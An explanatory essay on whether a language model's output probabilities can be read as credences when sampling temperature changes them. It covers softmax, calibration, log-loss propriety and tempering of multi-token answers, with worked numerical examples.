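# Is there a non-arbitrary sampling temperature for reading a language model's output probabilities as credences?

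## What is temperature, and why is it a problem for reading credences?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Researchers often read these probabilities as degrees of belief. If a model is asked whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and assigns 0.9 to "Yes", they would say it is 90% confident that he did. But the probability also depends on a number called the temperature, which a user or a company can change without changing the model itself. For the same question, the same model can assign 0.73 to "Yes" at one temperature and 0.98 at another. Anyone who treats the output as belief therefore has to say which temperature gives the right reading, and justify that choice by more than habit or convenience.

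### From scores to probabilities

Models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. For a given input the network computes one real number per token, the logit, and a higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next. Logits can be negative, and only the differences between them matter: as Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. A function called softmax does the conversion:

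p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ exp(x_i / T)

Here x_k is the logit of token k, p_k is its probability, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive and keeps the order of the logits, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. At T = 1 the logits are unchanged. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between them, and as T goes to 0 the top token's probability goes to 1 (unless two or more tokens tie for the highest logit). A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps, and as T goes to infinity every token's probability approaches the same value, which is 0.00002 for a vocabulary of 50,000.

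*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) gives an equivalent method that doesn't need logits. It raises each probability at T = 1 to the power β = 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The name "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system is in a given state, with energy in place of the negative logit. Since β is positive, changing the temperature never changes how the tokens rank by probability.

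To produce text, software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the input, and runs the network again for the next one. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. Temperature changes the probabilities, and so the lengths of the pieces, before the draw.

If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers and the logit for "Yes" is 2 higher than the logit for "No", softmax at temperature T gives "Yes" a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2/T)).

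| Temperature | Gap after dividing by T | Odds of "Yes" to "No" | Probability of "Yes" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 55 to 1 | 0.98 |

All three rows use the same question and the same weights, the learned numbers inside the network that determine the logits. The three values of T are only examples. Lowering T from very high to nearly 0 gives "Yes" every probability between 0.5 and 1. No temperature can put "Yes" below "No", so the model does favour "Yes", but it is unclear how strongly.

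In practice, the temperature setting varies a good deal. Aboulalaâ reports a default of 1.0 in the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 0.6 in the web interface of the Chinese developer DeepSeek; the closed chat products do not disclose theirs. Some recent models no longer let the user choose. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, reproduces an error message saying that only the default value of 1 is allowed, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5 can also return an error. In such cases the company still chose the temperature, and it could have chosen a different one for the same weights.

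### Credence and calibration

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1, which is different from a belief about chances. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference: believing with credence 0.99 that Paris is in France means believing it very firmly, not believing that there is a 99% chance that it is there. Many philosophers hold that credences should obey the laws of probability, so someone with credence 0.7 in a claim should have credence 0.3 in its negation. This requirement doesn't help us choose a temperature here, because the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" sum to 1 in every row of the table.

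A forecaster is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 70% turn out right, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose a model answers a hundred questions like the one in the table, each with a gap of 2 logits, and its favoured answer is right on 88 of them. Its probabilities are calibrated at T = 1, overconfident by ten percentage points at T = 0.5, and underconfident by fifteen at T = 2, although its favoured answers and their accuracy are the same at all three temperatures.

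The temperature at which a model's probabilities are calibrated is not necessarily the one at which they reveal its credences. People have sincere credences that are badly calibrated, and a system can produce calibrated numbers without believing anything. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, which raised the temperature problem in the form discussed here, quote a warning from machine-learning researchers that a model could achieve calibration simply by imitating a calibrated person. Good calibration at some temperature may be evidence that the numbers at that temperature are credences, but we need a further argument to conclude that they are.

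The kind of model also matters. Developers first produce a base model by training a network to predict text from an enormous collection. Most then do post-training, in which they show the model examples of good answers or reward it for outputs that people approve of or that pass automatic checks. The assistants that the public uses are post-trained. Post-training changes the weights and therefore the logits, so a probability of 0.88 at T = 1 results from different training in an assistant than in a base model.

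Mattei and Loureiro note that base models tend to be fairly well calibrated and that post-training with rewards tends to spoil this. Yet Hofweber and colleagues argue that base models lack beliefs. On their view, a belief must have the function of being true, whereas a base model's internal states have the function of matching text. Post-training for truthfulness can give those states the function of being true. If both points hold, the better-calibrated models have the weaker claim to credences.

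### Three ways to attribute a credence

Keeling and Street sort researchers' methods into three groups, a division still in use. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) adopt it in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, and *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) runs all three kinds of method alongside a measure based on hedging words. Temperature affects each kind in a different way.

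**Asking for a number.** The researcher asks the model, "How confident are you that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" and records a reply of "75%" as a credence of 0.75. But the digits are tokens, which software draws at random from a distribution that temperature changes, so a second run may give a different number. The numbers are also coarse. When Merdjanovska and colleagues asked the open model Qwen3-32B for its confidence on a standard sentiment classification dataset, it gave only eight distinct values, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%.

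**Sampling repeatedly** means asking the model the same question many times and counting its answers. If it answers "David Fincher" in 95 runs out of 100, the inferred credence is about 0.95. If it answers Fincher in 40, Sofia Coppola in 35 and Quentin Tarantino in 25, the inferred credence in Fincher is about 0.40. For one-token answers, the frequencies approach the output probabilities with more runs, so they depend on temperature just as much. If each name were a single token and the 40–35–25 split came from T = 1, Fincher's share would be 46% at T = 0.5 and 79% at T = 0.1, and it would approach 100% as T approached 0. A researcher sampling at T = 0.1 would therefore report that the model was fairly confident, while one sampling at T = 1 would report that it was in serious doubt.

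Researchers don't all use the same temperature. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample at T = 1 and pool answers that mean the same, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", before counting them. Merdjanovska and colleagues describe sampling methods as drawing several predictions "at a higher temperature".

To read a credence from the output probabilities, a researcher enters "Fincher directed *Fight Club*. True or False?" and looks up the probability of the token "True". If it is 0.75, the researcher takes the model's credence to be 0.75. This involves no sampling, and the temperature changes the number directly through the softmax formula. The method requires access to the probabilities, which several commercial interfaces do not provide. It also requires a bridge principle, a rule for converting token probabilities into credences in propositions,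 and Keeling and Street doubt that anyone has a satisfactory one.

Comparisons so far have not established which method works best, so we cannot simply adopt that method's temperature. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) collects conflicting results. Tian and colleagues found stated numbers better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, Ni and colleagues found token probabilities better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found agreement among samples better than stated numbers. The study also finds that the best method can change with the way one measures, even when the answers are identical.

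### Keeling and Street's objection

Keeling and Street take talk of a model's confidence at face value. When researchers attribute a credence to a model, they argue, the researchers mean the kind of mental state that helps explain what a person does, and the attribution is true or false accordingly. Whether models have such states they regard as plausible but unproven. Their worry about temperature arises even if one grants that models do, and it runs roughly as follows:

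1. If a language model has credences, they are internal to it, presumably encoded in its weights.
2. How often the model gives each answer, over many independent trials, depends in part on the temperature.
3. The temperature is a setting that the user chooses, and it is no part of the weights.
4. So the distribution of answers can change while the credences stay fixed, and it cannot reliably signal what they are.

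They direct the argument at repeated sampling but later extend the concern to the other two methods, because stated numbers and sampled answers both depend on the output probabilities, which temperature affects. They raise a similar worry about sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than p. A strict enough cut-off will make any model look consistent, so they suggest discarding no tokens.

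A signal can depend on an outside setting and still be useful. A thermometer's reading depends on whether the scale is Celsius or Fahrenheit, but it is still informative because we know how to convert between them. Softmax probabilities can be converted between temperatures too. Given the full set of probabilities at T = 0.5, anyone can compute the probabilities at T = 1 or T = 2, and the information is lost only at the limits of 0 and infinity. But while there is an agreed account of what a reading on each thermometer scale stands for, there is so far none for a model's probabilities at each temperature. The softmax formula doesn't determine whether 0.73, 0.88 or 0.98 is the degree of belief. The objection that the probabilities depend on temperature is therefore best understood as a demand for a reason to favour one reading, and it succeeds against anyone who reports a model's credence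 without giving one.

One could also doubt Premise 1 by holding that credences belong to the whole deployed system, including its decoding settings. Changing the temperature would then change what the system believes. Aboulalaâ observes that some companies now tune the decoder together with post-training, which lends this view a little support. But it would be odd if changing the temperature could make a system surer that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, with no new evidence about the film and no change to anything the network has learned. Most people who want to know what a model believes are asking about something more stable than that.

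There are three replies to the objection. Keeling and Street themselves offer one, that the temperature used in training, normally 1, has a special standing. Another comes from engineering, where, as Mattei and Loureiro describe, practitioners take a set of questions with known answers and choose the temperature at which the model's probabilities best fit those answers. A defender of this approach would say that the probabilities should be read as credences at the fitted temperature, whatever it turns out to be.

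The remaining reply is that no temperature has this status, because the probabilities were never degrees of belief. The main reason comes from Aboulalaâ, who argues that an output probability estimates how often a token follows a given stretch of text, not how firmly the model believes a claim. He still treats sampling at T = 1, with no tokens discarded, as the correct choice for studying the distribution that the model learned. One can therefore consistently hold that T = 1 is the right setting for finding out what text a model predicts and that no setting reveals what it believes.

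## Why might the training temperature be the right one?

Keeling and Street answer their own objection by appealing to how a model is trained. At each step, software computes a penalty, the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next in a real text. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and the process repeats over an enormous amount of text. The softmax that produces these probabilities uses a single temperature throughout training, typically 1. Keeling and Street argue that the probabilities at that temperature are the model's estimates of what comes next, reached by trial and error, and that other temperatures distort them. On this view, anyone who infers credences from sampled answers should sample at the training temperature.

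They give this reply a single paragraph, which doesn't explain why corrections during training would make only the probabilities at T = 1 right. The same weights produce the probabilities at T = 1 and at T = 0.5, so every correction to the first set also changed the second. The explanation depends on the kind of penalty that developers use and on where training tends to stop.

### What log loss rewards

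A scoring rule grades a probabilistic forecast against what actually happens. Suppose a forecaster believes outcomes follow the distribution Q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if she expects a better score from announcing Q than from announcing any other distribution. In symbols, S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P, with equality only when P = Q, where S(P, Q) is the expected score for announcing P when outcomes follow Q. The logarithmic score, which dates back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, has this property. Log loss is the same score with the sign flipped, so lower is better.

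Suppose that after a certain kind of sentence the next token is "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" otherwise, and that a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70 at T = 1. Its average log loss is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.611 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 changes 0.70 to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845. The average loss rises to 0.677 because the sharper forecast reduces the loss a little each time "Yes" follows but increases it much more each time "No" does.

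Log loss is one of several ways to grade a forecast, and the choice matters here. The linear score is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Accuracy is 1 if the outcome she rated most probable occurred and 0 otherwise.

| Temperature | Probability of "Yes" | Average log loss (lower is better) | Average linear score (higher is better) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
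| 2 | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.542 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.611 | 0.580 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.677 | 0.638 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 2.542 | 0.700 | 0.70 |

Gneiting and Raftery warn that the linear score is improper despite its intuitive appeal, and the table shows that the best policy under that score is to exaggerate as much as possible, which means using a temperature near 0. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. Since temperature never changes which token ranks first, every temperature gets the same accuracy, and a network trained for accuracy alone would have no privileged temperature. The case for the training temperature therefore depends on the fact that developers train language models with a strictly proper penalty. This is usually log loss, though other penalties, such as the quadratic (Brier) score, are also strictly proper.

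Propriety alone doesn't establish that T = 1 is the right temperature. The example assumed that the model's probability at T = 1 already matched the true frequency. If the model had given "Yes" 0.60 instead, lowering the temperature to about 0.48 would have raised that probability to 0.70 and reduced the loss. Real models don't match the true frequencies exactly, so the argument is incomplete without a reason to think that training removes errors that a change of temperature could fix.

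### Where training comes to rest

The last step in the network multiplies a vector h, which encodes the text so far, by a matrix of weights W, and the result is the list of logits, Wh. Multiplying every entry of W by some number β multiplies every logit by β, which has exactly the effect of setting the temperature to 1/β. So a change of temperature is also a change of weights, and one that the training algorithm could have made itself. (Some models use the same matrix to read tokens in, so that rescaling it would change more than the logits. Most of these have other scaling weights just before the matrix that can do the same job.)

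Suppose training has reached a stationary point, where the slope of the average log loss is zero in every direction the weights can move. Rescaling W is one of those directions, so the slope with respect to β is zero at β = 1. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the loss is a convex function of β, and strictly convex unless every prediction is a complete tie. A strictly convex curve has at most one flat point, its minimum, so no other temperature would give a lower loss on the training text. A model that always gave 0.60 to tokens that occur 70% of the time would not be at a stationary point, because roughly doubling W would lower its loss.

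Their Proposition 1 also gives the slope:

dL/dβ = (1/β) × (actual log loss − expected log loss)

L is the average log loss at inverse temperature β, measured on the tokens that actually came next. The expected log loss is what that average would be if the next tokens were drawn from the model's own probabilities, and it equals the average entropy of those probabilities. The slope of L with respect to β is zero when the actual and expected losses are equal, meaning that real text is on average as surprising as the model's probabilities imply. In the example, both losses are 0.611 at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the actual loss is 0.677 and the expected loss is 0.432, so the forecast is overconfident and a higher temperature would help. At T = 2, the actual loss is 0.631 and the expected loss is 0.671, so the forecast is underconfident.

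The statistician David Cox used the same idea as a test in 1958. According to Mattei and Loureiro, he took a set of yes-or-no forecasts with known outcomes, found the β that best fitted the outcomes, and asked whether it differed from 1. If β is above 1, the forecasts are in the right direction but "do not vary enough"; if it is between 0 and 1, they "vary too much". Medical researchers still use versions of the test to check risk predictions. If the stationarity argument is right, a language model's probabilities at the training temperature will pass Cox's test on the training text.

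Some direct evidence for this comes from text outside the training procedure. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured the log loss of base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families on human-written Wikipedia passages, stories and programming solutions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 or 0.8 raised the loss. Because the loss is convex in β, the best temperature in those tests must be above 0.95. They didn't test temperatures above 1, so the best temperature could be above 1.

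Passing Cox's test is weaker than being calibrated. The slope formula equates two averages, so overconfidence in some places can cancel underconfidence in others. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using logistic regression, a simple classifier that fits an S-shaped curve. Half the points belong to class 0 and lie anywhere between −3 and 1, and half belong to class 1 and lie anywhere between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1 the true probability of class 1 is always 0.5, but the fitted curve rises across that range. The classifier's best temperature is exactly 1, because it minimises log loss and can rescale its own logits, even though its probabilities are badly miscalibrated.

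Błasiok and colleagues also prove that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated under a strictly proper loss exactly when no rule for revising its probabilities, such as "whenever you were going to say 0.8, say 0.7", would lower the loss. Changing the temperature is one such rule. They show that approximate calibration requires only that no reasonably smooth revision lowers the loss much. They conjecture that large networks nearly meet this condition, because a few extra layers could carry out any such revision and training would probably have achieved the gain already. Their theorems cover yes-or-no predictions, and their argument about large networks is heuristic, so how well calibrated base models are has to be measured.

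### What can break the argument

The stationarity argument concerns the training loss on the training text. Mattei and Loureiro ask why engineers who fit a temperature after training ever find a value other than 1, since they use the same loss as in training. The usual explanation is overfitting. If a network ranks the right answer first on every training example, the training loss keeps falling as the logits grow, so there is no stationary point and the best temperature on those examples is 0. On new examples, where the network makes mistakes, the same logits are far too large. Błasiok and colleagues note that this explanation fits an earlier generation of image classifiers, which memorised small datasets. It fits language models less well, because the same words can continue in many ways and because many models are trained on each passage only once, which makes that passage nearly as good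 a test as new text. Mattei and Loureiro caution that overfitting may not fully explain the effect even in classifiers, since some heavily overparameterised models don't become steadily more overconfident as they grow.

Regularisation has the opposite effect. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, such as (λ/2)‖W‖², where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. At a stationary point of the combined objective, the slope of the log loss in β is then −λ‖W‖². Since this is negative, slightly larger logits would fit the training text better, and the best temperature is a little below 1. Results from Cao and colleagues suggest that any such effect is small in the models they tested. Label smoothing, which is also common, has a more predictable effect. It replaces the target "this token, with certainty" with, for example, 90% on the actual token and 10% spread over the whole vocabulary.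 The log loss is still strictly proper for these smoothed targets, so the best forecast for a token that follows 70% of the time becomes about 0.63.

Developers also tend to stop training when the computing budget runs out, not when the slope reaches zero. This is probably a minor problem for temperature, because rescaling the logits is about the simplest improvement available and a long training run is unlikely to have missed much of it.

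New data is the more serious difficulty for reading the probabilities as credences. The two losses balance on average over the whole training text, and questions about who directed *Fight Club* are a tiny and unusual part of that text. A model could be overconfident on all such questions and still pass Cox's test on the whole text if it were slightly underconfident elsewhere.

A model's own writing is another kind of new data. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) had several models write at length and measured the entropy of their next-word distributions. On real text, the loss of OpenAI's GPT-2 corresponded to choosing among about 24 equally likely next words. When the model continued from its own output, the entropy of its predictions rose to the equivalent of about 61. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models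 of up to about 70 billion parameters. Entropy starts near the log loss on human text and climbs as the output grows longer, and on ordinary prose it climbs about as fast in larger models as in smaller ones. A model may forecast each token well when the preceding text is human, but small errors in its own output lead to contexts that did not appear in training. The stationarity argument therefore gives much less support to the probabilities late in a long answer sampled at T = 1 than to those for the first few tokens.

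Braverman and colleagues proved that one fitted exponent can restore the match between a model's entropy and its loss. But that exponent applies to the probabilities of whole texts, and computing it exactly would require summing over every possible text. The ordinary temperature setting adjusts probabilities one token at a time, so its effect is different.

### The number 1 is a convention

The argument favours the distribution that the training software scored. That distribution is usually the one at T = 1, but the number depends on how the logits are scaled. If someone multiplies all of a model's logits by c and then samples at T = c, every probability stays the same. A company could double the output weights of its model before releasing it and tell users to sample at T = 2. The "Yes" with a lead of 2 logits would then lead by 4. Its probability would still be 0.88 at T = 2, but it would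 be 0.98 at T = 1.

The temperature a user requests can differ from the one applied, even when the weights haven't changed. DeepSeek states in the model card for V3-0324 that a temperature of 1.0 in an API request becomes 0.3 inside the model, because many users leave the setting at its default and 0.3 works better. If one of two options leads by 2 logits, a user who requests 1.0 and assumes it was applied would get a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.88.

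Some developers have also trained at other temperatures. In *Softmax Tempering for Training Neural Machine Translation Models*, Dabre and Fujita (2020) trained translation models with the logits divided by a number between 1.2 and 10 before computing the loss. They wanted to stop the models from memorising small datasets, and the best values for translation between English and 11 Asian languages were mostly between 3 and 5. The networks learned larger logits, which kept the loss low despite the division. Dabre and Fujita then dropped the division when they used the models, which made the output distributions much sharper than those of ordinary models. Suppose a model trained at T = 4 gives a word a probability of 0.70 at that temperature, and a single rival has the rest. At T = 1, the same model gives the word 0.97. This did no harm to translation, because they wanted the most likely sentence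 and not a degree of confidence. But anyone reading credences from such a model should read them at T = 4, the temperature at which it was trained.

A developer may have purely practical reasons for choosing one training temperature over another. In *Temperature check*, Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020) trained image and sentiment classifiers at many inverse temperatures (β) and found that the best β was often far from 1, with good results anywhere from 0.01 to 10 depending on the network. They attribute the effect to how β changes the course of learning, not to how confident the finished model is. The training temperature therefore has no epistemic meaning of its own and matters only because it determines which distribution is compared with the data.

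Distillation complicates the rule slightly. A developer trains a small "student" model to match the probabilities of a large "teacher", often after softening both with a temperature such as 4. The training temperature is then 4, but the target is a flattened version of the teacher's forecasts rather than real text. A student that matched this target perfectly would have the teacher's logits, up to an added constant, and so would match the teacher at every temperature. If the teacher learned from text at T = 1, the student's probabilities also estimate how text continues at T = 1. The rule should therefore be to use the temperature at which a model achieves the lowest possible loss when its probabilities equal the real frequencies. In ordinary training this is the temperature used in the loss, but in distillation it may not be.

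### From the best forecast to a belief

Even if all this is right, it concerns the quality of forecasts, and the original question was about credences. Keeling and Street grant that the training temperature avoids distortion, but they say we still lack a positive reason to treat the distribution of a model's answers as evidence of its credences.

Because of its history, strict propriety can look like a reason to favour the training temperature. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts that in the 1970s, proper scoring rules became both a tool for judging forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology and a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. If a weather forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70% and her pay depends on log loss, she does best by saying 70%, so her employer can treat her forecast as her belief. Training penalised the language model by log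 loss, so its output at the scored temperature might similarly seem to be an honest report.

But Gneiting and Raftery distinguish two uses of scoring rules, and this reasoning mixes them up. In elicitation, a person already has a belief and chooses what to announce, and the rule gives her a motive to announce that belief. In estimation, a statistician has a formula with adjustable numbers and uses the rule to pick the numbers that best fit the data. Training a language model is estimation. An algorithm changes the network's weights to lower the loss, and the output changes with them; the network doesn't choose its output. It need not have any prior opinion that the output could report truthfully or falsely. A logistic regression that predicts loan defaults also minimises log loss, and few people would say that it believes anything about the borrowers.

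The best reply is that people don't choose their credences either. A forecaster chooses what to say, but her confidence comes from years of forecasts and corrections, and she couldn't raise it by deciding to. Training is more like the process that made her 70% confident than like her decision to say so. On this view, the output distribution is the model's degree of confidence about the next token, or a direct expression of it, and no separate opinion has to lie behind it. This fits the functionalism that Keeling and Street think machine credences would require, which holds that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a system. Feedback from outcomes is a large part of what shapes a credence, and a language model got that feedback on its distribution at the training temperature. The loan formula shows that such feedback is not enough for belief, so a defender has to add that language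 models use their estimates in a much richer way, in reasoning and in answering questions. Keeling and Street regard that claim as plausible but unproven.

Defenders of the reply may not welcome its implication that a model's credences depend partly on its history. Suppose two networks have identical weights and favour a certain token by 2 logits. Developers trained one at T = 1 on text in which that token follows 88% of the time, and the other at T = 2 on text in which it follows 73% of the time. Both are at a stationary point. If the scored distribution gives the credence, their credences are 0.88 and 0.73, although the networks are internally identical. The weights alone then don't encode a credence, contrary to the assumption behind Keeling and Street's objection. One can accept this. Hofweber and colleagues already tie belief to what a state has the function of doing, and functions usually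 depend on history. But someone who thinks that credences must be entirely internal can't use the training temperature to read them, unless something inside the network turns out to mark the scale.

A newspaper reader who is paid under a strictly proper rule to predict tomorrow's headlines will report how likely she thinks each one is to appear, even if she expects it to be false. Similarly, log loss on text supports reading the probability of "Yes" at the training temperature as a credence that "Yes" comes next. Reading it as a credence that Fincher directed *Fight Club* also requires a bridge principle connecting what the text is likely to say with what is likely to be true.

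## What do other temperatures distort?

Keeling and Street hold that temperatures other than the training temperature distort the model's estimates. It isn't obvious what they distort, since changing the temperature preserves the ranking of the tokens and affects the spread of each next-token distribution in a regular way. Mattei and Loureiro show that lowering the temperature makes the distribution more concentrated, as measured by entropy or nearly any other standard measure. They also prove that if multiplying the logits by a matrix and adding constants never changes which token ranks first, it has the same effect on the probabilities as a change of temperature.

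The laws of probability don't rule out any temperature either, even for whole strings. At every temperature, multiplying the next-token probabilities along a string gives a proper distribution over strings of any fixed length. If a person took her credences about such strings from T = 0.5, no set of bets she regarded as fair would guarantee her a loss. With two possible tokens, one can't even tell from the probabilities that the temperature has changed. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that a model sampled at another temperature then behaves exactly like a more or less confident model sampled at T = 1. Problems arise when one combines the probabilities of different strings, for instance to find the probability of an answer that a model can word in two ways.

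### Answers with more than one wording

Lowering the temperature can reverse the ranking of two answers while preserving the ranking of the strings that express them. Suppose a model is unsure which city hosted a certain conference. At T = 1 it gives 0.3 to the string "Paris", 0.3 to "It's Paris" and 0.4 to "Rome". The two Paris strings belong to one answer class, the set of all strings that express the same answer, so Paris has 0.6 in total. Setting T = 0.5 squares each probability and rescales, which gives 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47, and Paris falls to 0.53. Rome overtakes Paris below a temperature of about 0.415, and at T = 0.1 Paris has only 0.10. A researcher sampling at T = 0.1 would report strong confidence in Rome, even though the model favours Paris by three to two at T = 1.

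The researcher could instead have added the probabilities of the two wordings first and then tempered the totals, which means raising each to the power β = 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.5, the probability of Paris would then have risen to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69.

The two procedures agree only at β = 1. Let a and b be the probabilities of two wordings of one answer. Tempering first gives the answer a weight of a^β + b^β, and merging first gives it (a + b)^β. If we divide both weights by (a + b)^β and write x for a / (a + b), they become x^β + (1 − x)^β and 1. Since x and 1 − x are strictly between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, the first weight is less than 1 when β is above 1 and greater than 1 when β is below 1. Tempering first therefore gives an answer with several wordings less weight than merging first does at low temperatures (β > 1), and more at high temperatures (β < 1).

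The size of the effect depends on how many wordings each answer has. In the table below, Paris always has a total probability of 0.60 at T = 1, split evenly among its wordings, and Rome has a single wording with probability 0.40.

| Wordings of "Paris" | Paris at T = 0.5 | Paris at T = 1 | Paris at T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
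| 10 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The example supports the training temperature, but it relies on the earlier argument about log loss to justify starting from the distribution at T = 1. Someone who regarded the distribution at T = 0.5 as the model's real opinion could add up the wordings there, get 0.53, and object that moving to T = 1 distorts it. But log loss fits the model's probabilities at T = 1 to the frequencies in the training data. If 60% of the training text that answers this question says Paris, a well-trained model's total at T = 1 will be about 0.60 however people phrase it. At any other temperature, the total also depends on how many ways people have of saying "Paris", which has no bearing on where the conference was.

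Asking for a single letter, or for just "True" or "False", avoids most of the problem. Open questions can't be answered this way, and they are where researchers most often resort to repeated sampling.

### Tokens and whole strings

The example so far applies the temperature to whole strings, but real software applies it to one token at a time. The results are the same if the three strings start with different tokens and each start allows only one continuation. But if "Paris, France" replaces "It's Paris", both Paris wordings start with the token "Paris", which has probability 0.6 at the first step. At T = 0.5 the software turns 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.69 and 0.31, then splits the 0.69 evenly between the two continuations. The total for Paris is 0.69, whereas tempering whole strings would still give 0.53. The order of the strings also changes. "Rome" was the most likely string at T = 1, with 0.40,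 but it now has 0.31 and each Paris wording has 0.35.

Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call the usual method myopic and give an example in which the strings mean different things. A model choosing an action gives probability 0.3 each to "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", and 0.1 to irrelevant text. Lowering the temperature suppresses the irrelevant text, but it also makes the three actions unequal, because "tap" has the combined probability of two actions at the first step. At T = 0.5, each "tap" action rises to about 0.39 and "close door" falls to about 0.20 (counting the irrelevant text as one token). As T approaches 0, so does the probability of "close door". Anyone who read these numbers as credences about the best action would see a preference for tapping that exists only because two of the phrases start with the same word.

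Tempering whole strings and tempering token by token can give different results because they rescale differently. The first method raises each string's probability to the power β and divides by the same constant for every string. The second divides at each step by Z = Σ p_i^β, where the p_i are the next-token probabilities at that point, so the divisors can differ between strings. At β = 1 every Z equals 1, and the two methods agree. When β is above 1 (a low temperature), Z is smaller where the next-token probabilities are more evenly spread. Token-by-token tempering therefore favours strings that pass through such points, compared with tempering whole strings.

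Tempering whole strings exactly requires summing over every possible string, so Shih and colleagues trained models to approximate it. They tested the models on multiple-choice analogy questions in which three of the four options shared a first word. With token-by-token sampling at a temperature of 0, GPT-2 large rose from 29.0% to 31.7% correct after the extra training, but the smallest GPT-2 fell from 27.5% to 23.0%. Whole-string and token-by-token tempering certainly differ mathematically, but how much the difference matters for accuracy seems to vary with the model.

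Lowering the temperature token by token can also make a model's whole output less certain. Mattei and Loureiro construct a model that outputs two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is 1 with probability 0.51, but after a 0 it is 1 with probability 0.01.

| Temperature | First token is 1 | String "00" | String "11" | Total entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
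| 1 | 0.51 | 0.485 | 0.260 | 1.074 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.480 | 0.270 | 1.053 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.401 | 0.358 | 1.077 |

In the two-token example, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the entropy over whole strings, the opposite of what users expect. The second token is close to a coin toss after a 1 and nearly certain after a 0. Cooling makes a first token of 1 more likely, so the model reaches the coin toss more often, and over part of the temperature range this raises the entropy more than the sharpening at each step lowers it. The most likely string at T = 1 is "00". After a tiny initial rise, its probability falls as the model cools, and "11" overtakes it at about T = 0.083. Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether real language models behave like this. But the example shows that a low temperature doesn't simply exaggerate a model's confidence in whole answers, so there is no general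 rule for correcting the exaggeration. A researcher who has recorded only how often a model gave each answer at T = 0.5 can't work out the frequencies at T = 1 without the probabilities at every step.

### Learning from evidence

Credences should also respond sensibly to evidence. The simplest test case is a coin of unknown bias. Laplace showed that if every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1) / (n + 2). Suppose a model's next-token probabilities at T = 1 follow this rule exactly. Setting T = 0.5 squares the odds, so the odds on heads become 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1 after one toss that lands heads, and 9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1 after two.

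| Sequence | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HHT | 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| HTH | 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| THH | 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05 |

All three sequences have two heads and a tail. They are equally probable at T = 1 but not at T = 0.5. For a general β, HHT and HTH have the same probability when 3^β + 1 = 2^(β+1), and the only positive solution is β = 1.

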